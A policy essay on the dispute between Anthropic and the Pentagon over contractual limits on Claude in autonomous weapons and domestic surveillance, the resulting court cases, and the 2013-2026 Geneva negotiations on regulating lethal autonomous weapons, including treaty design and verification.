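Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model that American defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon hired four AI companies: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms allowed the military to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans.

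The fullest public account of what happened next is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which quotes both sides' emails and memos. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

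Anthropic objected to the use of Claude in autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the model was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail and were not an attempt to second-guess military operations. He objected to surveillance because he thought the law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, so a promise to stay within the law would not have settled that objection. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

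Better models would weaken the first objection, but they would strengthen the second, because they would make mass surveillance easier.

The Pentagon's case was mainly about authority. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the formal case in a four-page memo on 2 March. He objected that Anthropic wanted to restrict the military beyond what the law required and to have a role in approving its operations. He also complained that the company had become hostile in the press and had questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

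Michael later said that the "approval role" referred to a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic told the department it would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. A military could reasonably refuse this, since a crew with a missile approaching can't wait for a supplier's permission. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It could not see the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The limits were therefore less dangerous to an operation than Michael suggested, and also easier for the military to break without the company finding out.

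The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the dispute was over future uses and who would control them. Allowing "all lawful uses" would have left Directive 3000.09 as one of the main limits on Claude in weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive without a vote.

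Both sides also described the technology as hard to predict. Michael called Claude a "black box" in his memo, while the directive requires weapons technology that the relevant staff can understand, audit and explain. Michael's office takes part in the first senior review. If he applied his own description there, an autonomous weapon controlled by Claude should have difficulty passing, which is close to what Anthropic had been saying.

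### How the government responded

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. In early March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, and the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove its products within 180 days.

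Congress wrote the older of those laws for cases where an adversary might sabotage military technology. The Pentagon did not seem to treat Anthropic as that kind of risk. Hegseth had just threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, was deploying Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

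Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reported that OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the measures against Anthropic. In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called the safeguards that OpenAI had reportedly negotiated "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records obtained through a lawsuit to describe close ties between the military and all four companies. Under Hegseth's January order, new contracts with OpenAI, Google or xAI should allow any lawful use, so any promises in them about autonomous weapons would add little unless they went further than existing law and policy. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

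### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts because they rested on different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had exceeded the older law. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was a lack of trust, based largely on the company's public statements. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so she did not decide whether a company should be able to limit how the military uses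 its product.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, objected that she had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "had ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 procurement law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May he had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao had called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That reasoning seems weak as a case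 against Anthropic in particular, because the Pentagon's replacements for Claude are also language models. The majority had a better argument in judges' usual deference to the military on security. In April the court had already stressed its reluctance to manage the military's choice of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

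On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The industry association CCIA made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), warning of uncertainty for other suppliers. On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed similar rulings before (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

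The request still appeared to be pending at the start of December 2026. Unless the full court intervenes, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, although Lin rejected the much broader campaign against Anthropic.

The Pentagon is replacing Anthropic's models without waiting for the courts. By June it was testing alternatives from OpenAI, Google and xAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). By September it had moved 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026), and it was due to move the rest by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

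### Who should set the limit

That move shows the main weakness of a limit set by contract, which is that it binds the military only while the military needs that supplier. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic in little more than seven months. The limit could last longer if every leading AI company insisted on it, but then a few unelected executives would be making defence policy. Another company might use the same power to stop the military from defending an ally.

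Still, a supplier may know better than its customer how its product fails. An aircraft manufacturer can refuse to approve its jet for carrier landings without usurping the navy's authority. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons was mostly a warning about how its product could fail, and a company should be able to give such a warning, or decline the work, without the government trying to ruin it. Its limit on domestic surveillance, however, was a judgement about how a government should treat its citizens, and legislators should make that judgement.

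The Pentagon is better placed than Congress to write the technical rules. It can test weapons against secret intelligence about the enemy and revise a directive faster than Congress can pass a law. But the officials who review a weapon work for the department that wants it, and they can approve the weapon or waive the review in secret. A defense secretary who considers the directive too restrictive can change it and tell Congress within 30 days.

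Congress should therefore set the outer limits on autonomy in weapons. A law would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the software, and voters could see who had supported it. Congress could, for example, forbid autonomous weapons from selecting people as targets, or require its own approval for any exception. The law should avoid vague terms. Presidents have exploited the undefined word "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution, and the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be even easier to stretch. Limits on targets, area and running time would be harder to evade. The directive could then cover testing and training, which change too quickly for legislation.

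### The US case against a binding treaty

US administrations have resisted similar limits in international law. In February 2023, a few weeks after revising the directive, the United States proposed a nonbinding political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. At the Geneva conference in November 2026, it still wanted a nonbinding agreement.

The main US legal argument is that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks, whatever the weapon. American officials also say that it is too early to ban a technology that is still developing, because a ban could rule out weapons that would spare civilians. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States gave several examples of how such technology could do this. Munitions can disarm themselves if they miss, so that they don't kill someone years later. Software can warn commanders that civilians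 are nearby or predict the damage from a blast. Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate. Robots can reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence, as Arkin also argued.

Most of these benefits don't require a machine to select targets. A munition can disarm itself with a timer, and a warning about civilians is just as useful to a person deciding whether to attack. Only the argument about automated targeting depends on autonomy, and a treaty could still allow some automated targeting, as the ICRC's proposal does. The war in Ukraine also suggests that greater accuracy doesn't guarantee less harm overall if it leads an army to attack more often.

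Human Rights Watch objected that Directive 3000.09 does nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. This should worry the Pentagon as well as campaigners, because US weapons reviews do not restrain China or Russia.

The best American reply is that a treaty might not restrain them either. A drone that needs an operator's approval can become autonomous with a software change, and an inspector examining its exterior could not tell, as the dispute over Libya showed. A government that kept to the treaty could therefore face autonomous weapons that its enemy had hidden. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. But most countries have never built biological weapons, and the ban makes it harder for those that do to admit it or sell them openly.

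The claim that it is too early to write rules is less convincing. The Pentagon has worked with a definition of autonomous weapons since 2012. Some of its exemptions distinguish weapons that attack objects from those that attack people, and it requires autonomous weapons to keep to the area and time their commanders intend. A treaty could use the same distinctions, although negotiators would have to make them firm limits that no single government could waive.

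## The Geneva negotiations, 2013 to 2026

A treaty could bind many countries at once, which neither the Pentagon nor Congress can do. Governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause needless suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years drafting "an instrument", but they did not agree on whether it would be legally binding.

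### How one country can block an agreement

The CCW is a framework treaty. Its 128 parties add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. The five protocols so far, the latest from 2003, cover fragments that X-rays can't detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left behind after a war. A protocol binds only the countries that join it. The one on blinding lasers had 111 members in May 2026, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

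The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if nobody objects. Each of the 128 parties therefore has a veto, though a government that dislikes a text can instead let it through and put its own reading on record. The veto affects the wording long before the final decision, because negotiators take out phrases they know one country will refuse.

The consensus rule has a purpose, because the major military powers might stay away if other countries could outvote them. In September 2026 India called the CCW the right forum because it brings those powers together with many other countries, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

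In November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decided to hold an informal meeting on autonomous weapons the following year. In 2016 they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, which any party can attend. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, which affirmed that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that responsibility for using them cannot pass to a machine. Few governments disputed either point, so the principles did little to settle whether new law was needed. In 2023 fourteen delegations submitted a complete draft treaty, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, but the group never adopted it.

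That November the parties told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, called this a "carefully crafted formula" in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The wording allowed countries that wanted a treaty to treat the elements as a first draft and opponents to treat them as notes from a discussion. The chair wrote a "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it over the next two years. By August 2026 more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of that text, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

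### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

Most supporters of a treaty want a two-tier approach that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes banning unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people directly. For all others, it proposes limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, scale and situations of use.

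The ban on targeting people rests partly on Christof Heyns's argument about dignity and partly on a practical problem. A tank remains a lawful target until somebody destroys or abandons it, but a soldier stops being one as soon as he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. A machine that attacks people has to detect that change and also distinguish fighters from civilians who may look just like them.

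Distinguishing between people and objects has odd results, though. A machine could attack an army truck and kill the driver, but would have to spare him once he stepped out. The distinction makes more sense for tanks, which civilians don't drive, than for trucks, which they do. In 2021 the ICRC therefore recommended that the autonomous weapons it would still allow be used only against objects that are military by nature, such as radars and tanks. This would rule out attacks on an ordinary truck that soldiers had borrowed.

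The ICRC cites blinding lasers as a precedent because countries banned them in 1995, before their use became widespread. The comparison fits the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which are still rare enough to ban early, better than the proposed restrictions on other autonomous weapons. Guns like Phalanx have selected targets automatically since 1980, so it is too late to restrict them before anyone has them.

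### What 128 countries agreed in September

The expert group adopted its final text on 4 September 2026. Le Poidevin (2026) reported that day, in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, that American and Russian opposition had made diplomats doubt the group would adopt it.

The text describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a weapon combined with technology that can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, and that can cause death. It excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the timing and the specific target or group of targets. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a specific group could be a particular formation but not a whole category of targets. Directive 3000.09 draws a similar distinction, which probably made the definition easier for the United States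 to accept.

The text requires "control and human judgment" for compliance with the law. Italy pointed out that people can exercise these indirectly, and Turkey recorded its understanding that nobody needs to control a weapon constantly. As under the directive, a commander might therefore satisfy the text without approving each attack.

It also lists ways to comply. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of an operation as appropriate, and make it possible to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. The measures are sensible, but each army decides for itself what is "appropriate" and "feasible".

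American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation. They removed requirements in earlier drafts that the weapons be predictable and reliable, that states take ethics into account, and that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had seen. Austria publicly complained of important deletions and last-minute changes by "a few delegations", without naming them.

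The deleted review requirement was unworkable for weapons like Phalanx, because nobody can review each missile before Phalanx fires at it. An exception for such weapons would have solved this. But the requirement would have done little about a system like Lavender unless it also set a standard for the review, because officers in Gaza already spent about 20 seconds looking at each name.

Deleting "predictable" seems harder to justify. Brazil said the final text failed even to recognise that existing law prohibits weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The chair pointed out that the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances, which partly covers predictability.

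Delegations disagreed about whether the two tiers had survived. France said the report confirmed them, while Cuba regretted their loss. The ICRC said the group had failed to agree on specific bans or restrictions and had mostly reaffirmed general principles of humanitarian law, which seems the most accurate reading. The table compares the two on weapons discussed earlier.

| Weapon | ICRC proposal | September text |
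| --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx firing at missiles | Allowed within limits | Allowed, with general duties |
| Harpy searching for radars | Allowed within limits | Allowed, with general duties |
| Munition that hunts soldiers by itself | Banned | No specific ban |
| Weapon whose users can't foresee what it will attack | Banned | No specific ban, though existing law may forbid it |
| Drone that guides itself to the vehicle its pilot chose | Outside the rules | Outside the definition |
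| Lavender | Outside the rules, as it is not a weapon | Outside the definition |

The text is not binding, and Turkey insisted that it should never become the basis for a treaty.

### What governments wanted next

A week later, delegations met to prepare for the CCW's five-yearly Review Conference, which would decide what to do with the text. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, because humanitarian law already covers weapons that use AI. It accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war.

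The United States also considers existing law sufficient. In a paper of 4 November it added that governments could update a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for countries to ratify it. Both points are true, but a government can also abandon a non-binding document at any time.

India wanted a mandate that left plenty of time for further discussion. It warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security situations, an understandable point from a country that borders two nuclear-armed rivals. Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but said that a premature treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out.

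China supported developing rules inside the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to all. It abstained in the General Assembly vote in October, but in November it was among the countries that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, according to a summary of The Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). China may find a protocol easy to support because it defines unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly. In a 2022 paper, it described them as weapons that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A ban limited to those weapons would not cover most of China's drones.

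Ukraine also expressed support or willingness, although it has more reason than almost any country to want such weapons. The summary does not explain Ukraine's position. Most Ukrainian guided drones attack targets that a pilot has chosen, so the September definition would not cover them, and a treaty could restrict Russian drones that select targets without a pilot. But Ukraine would give up an option it might need if it ran short of pilots.

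Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty. Austria wanted to avoid differing national interpretations of the law. Mexico argued that further discussion would only go over the same issues, and that governments should settle their remaining differences in negotiations. Panama proposed cutting the meetings to five days a year if the parties merely extended the old mandate.

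The positions of France and Germany are less clear. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reports that both were among 50 states that on 22 October called for a strict negotiating mandate. In November The Guardian listed both among countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have wanted negotiations to begin without promising to accept a treaty at the end. France had told the September meeting that it was flexible about the mandate.

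Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted negotiations limited to one year and a ban on weapons that target people. It also worried that the talks had narrowed to whether a weapon complies with existing law. A weapon could comply and still leave people with very little control over whom it kills.

### The October vote and the rival mandates

The UN General Assembly can act by majority, so no single country can block it. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the CCW's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. A year earlier, 156 states had supported a weaker resolution that referred only to future negotiation.

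Such a vote puts pressure on governments but doesn't oblige them to act. The vote count also overstates support for a treaty, because "an instrument" may be non-binding. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that have supported a binding instrument. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that, at the November conference, the group counted 98 that supported negotiating one or were open to doing so.

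By then several proposals were in circulation. The seven leading states wanted a draft protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a five-year mandate, with a first version of a non-binding document after three years and a report to the next Review Conference in 2031. The table compares these proposals with the mandate that the conference adopted.

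| Mandate | What the group would produce | Deadline | Meeting days by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven states | Draft protocol | 2027 | 25 |
| Schialer | Draft protocol | 2028 | 30 |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 30 |
| Adopted | An instrument whose legal status is undecided | 2028 | 20 |

The adopted mandate gives negotiators fewer days than any of the three proposals would have. The group needed 30 days to agree on the September text.

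### The last night of the Review Conference

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked its agenda. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

The most detailed account of what followed is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which records how the wording changed. It is not neutral, because it appeared in a newsletter from Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law.

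| Time | Proposed task |
| --- | --- |
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts that would probably be a protocol, then the same without that presumption |
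| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was, since the CCW is already a framework. By 2 a.m. the treaty's supporters had given up any promise that the result would be binding. The remaining commitments were to negotiate and to include prohibitions and restrictions, the two tiers. Russia reportedly objected to both. The head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

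On the final day of the conference, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair because the closed talks excluded several countries that are not CCW parties. The conference ended just before 5 a.m. with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately stalled, while the Americans had looked for wording that everyone could accept. Both accounts can be true, because the United States opposed a binding result and Russia opposed even the word "negotiate". The United States might have accepted the 2 a.m. text, which didn't promise a treaty, but under the consensus rule any single state could block it.

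### What the new mandate leaves undecided

According to 日本時事新聞, the adopted document requires the group to produce an instrument "without prejudging its nature", a phrase the parties also used in 2023. The instrument is to set out how humanitarian law applies to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put that into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

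The mandate therefore doesn't settle whether there will be any new law, whether it will ban anything, or whether machines may target people. But it moves the work forward a little, because the group will now write the instrument itself rather than just its elements. The first session begins on 1 March 2027.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcomed the outcome. The ICRC regretted that it lacked a clear mandate to negotiate, and campaigners criticized it more harshly.

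The pessimistic reading seems closer to the truth. For this process to produce a binding treaty, the expert group would have to recommend one and the parties would then have to adopt it, both by consensus. Russia or the United States could block it at either step. Countries would still have to join after adoption. The blinding laser protocol took almost three years to come into force after it was adopted. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would bind its first members in the second half of 2031.

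### Ways around the veto

Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of the parties agree (at least 65 of 128), the UN secretary-general must call a conference open to all states. Campaigners had recommended this as a fallback before November. However, the conference can adopt a protocol only "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could use that phrase to claim their veto again.

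The General Assembly offers a second route, which states have used before to get around a veto. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. The October vote suggests that supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could also find a majority there, although some of the 163 states that voted in favour would probably drop out if the resolution demanded a binding treaty.

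Governments can also leave the UN altogether, as they did with landmines and cluster munitions, bombs that scatter many smaller ones.

| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What happened in the CCW | Parties tightened the rules in May 1996 but did not ban the weapon | Parties could not agree to negotiate a ban in November 2006 |
| Who led the way out | Canada | Norway |
| When countries signed a treaty | December 1997 | December 2008 |
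| Time from launching the process to signing | 14 months | 22 months |
| Some who stayed out | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India |

Both processes were fast because they admitted only countries that accepted the goal. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munition treaty, told The Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months, which is plausible given the dates.

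The comparison with landmines is less encouraging in other respects. By the 1990s landmines were maiming civilians long after wars had ended, many armies could manage without them, and it was clear what counted as a landmine. Autonomous weapons have few confirmed victims so far, and armies expect them to become more important every year, so a country that gives them up may be giving up much more than one that gave up landmines.

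South Africa warned in September that moving to another forum could divide countries further. That would matter most if the CCW were close to a result, which is hard to argue after November.

### Whether anyone could check compliance

A missile treaty can rely on counting because missiles are large and take time to build, but counting is nearly useless for limiting autonomy. A country might declare 100,000 drones that cannot attack without a pilot's approval, and inspectors might test 1,000 of them and find no violation. The following week, the country could install different software on all 100,000 without changing how they look.

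The wording of the treaty affects how much inspectors could prove. The September definition depends on what a system can do, so the wreckage of a drone with target-recognition software and no radio receiver would be good evidence that it was an autonomous weapon. But to prove that the user had broken a limit on area or time, inspectors would need records of how the user had set the drone.

A ban on weapons that target people would be hard to verify. Inspectors who found software for recognising people might conclude that a drone was designed to target them, but a drone needs the same software to notice civilians near a tank and call off its attack. To distinguish the two uses, inspectors would need the code that determines what the drone does after it recognises someone, and Turkey has already said that nothing in the September text should require states to share their source code.

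Records of attacks are more promising. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including what the operator saw and when they approved the attack. The army would run the record through a formula that produces a short code, and send only the code to an international body. The code reveals nothing about the attack, but any later change to the record would produce a different code. If investigators suspected a violation, they could ask for the record and use the code to check that nobody had altered it.

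This would stop an army from rewriting its records after an accusation, but not from programming a false approval into every record or keeping no record of illegal attacks. It would also work only if governments opened their records to investigators, which Russia, for example, is very unlikely to do during a war.

Outsiders could sometimes detect large violations from the pace of fighting. If drones flown by 200 pilots attacked 1,000 separate targets in one minute, each pilot would have had 12 seconds per target. Investigators would have good reason to doubt that people had chosen the targets, though the army could reply that officers had approved a list beforehand. A small number of autonomous attacks among thousands of piloted ones would be almost impossible to find.

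A treaty on autonomous weapons could deter some violations, but countries could not verify compliance as they can under a missile treaty. That is not unusual for treaties on the conduct of war. The blinding laser protocol has no inspections either, and a laser that measures distance can look much like one that damages eyes. Countries appear to have kept to it anyway, and the United States, Russia and China have joined. But blinding lasers were never very useful, so countries had little reason to cheat.

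### A treaty without the main military powers

Landmines and cluster munitions also provide the best evidence on whether a treaty can influence countries that refuse to join. The United States never joined the cluster munition treaty, but its last manufacturer, Textron, stopped making the weapons in 2016, partly because investors and foreign customers had begun to avoid them. The treaty's influence was limited once a major war came. Russia has used cluster munitions widely in Ukraine, Ukraine has used them too, and the United States sent Ukraine more in 2023.

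States can also leave a treaty after joining it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced in 2025 that they would withdraw from the landmine treaty because they feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia did not join would put these countries in the same position. If Russian drones could keep attacking after losing their radio link and theirs could not, jamming would hurt these countries more than Russia. Singapore's warning about a treaty without the most capable states applies most strongly to them.

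That argument is weaker for most countries, which don't border a hostile great power and will buy autonomous weapons from abroad, if at all. A treaty could stop its members from buying, selling or hosting them, which would shrink the market for a munition like the Kargu-2 even if Turkey stayed out. It would also give courts and investigators in member states a clear rule to apply. In a war like Libya's, where outside powers supply most of the advanced weapons, a treaty would help only if the suppliers or the countries they send the weapons through had joined.

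A narrow treaty would have the best chance of keeping its members. A frontline state could accept a ban on machines that target people and still use autonomous weapons against tanks, radars and missiles, the targets that matter most in stopping an invasion. The ban would weaken its defence somewhat, since much of the fighting in Ukraine is against small groups of infantry, but its pilots could still attack infantry with remotely operated drones.

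The governments that want such a ban could start negotiating it now and still attend the CCW meetings until 2028. These governments would lose little by preparing a second text, even if the meetings produced a binding protocol. If Russia or the United States blocked the protocol again, the other treaty would be almost ready to sign, and its supporters would not have waited two more years while armies built the weapons it was meant to prevent.
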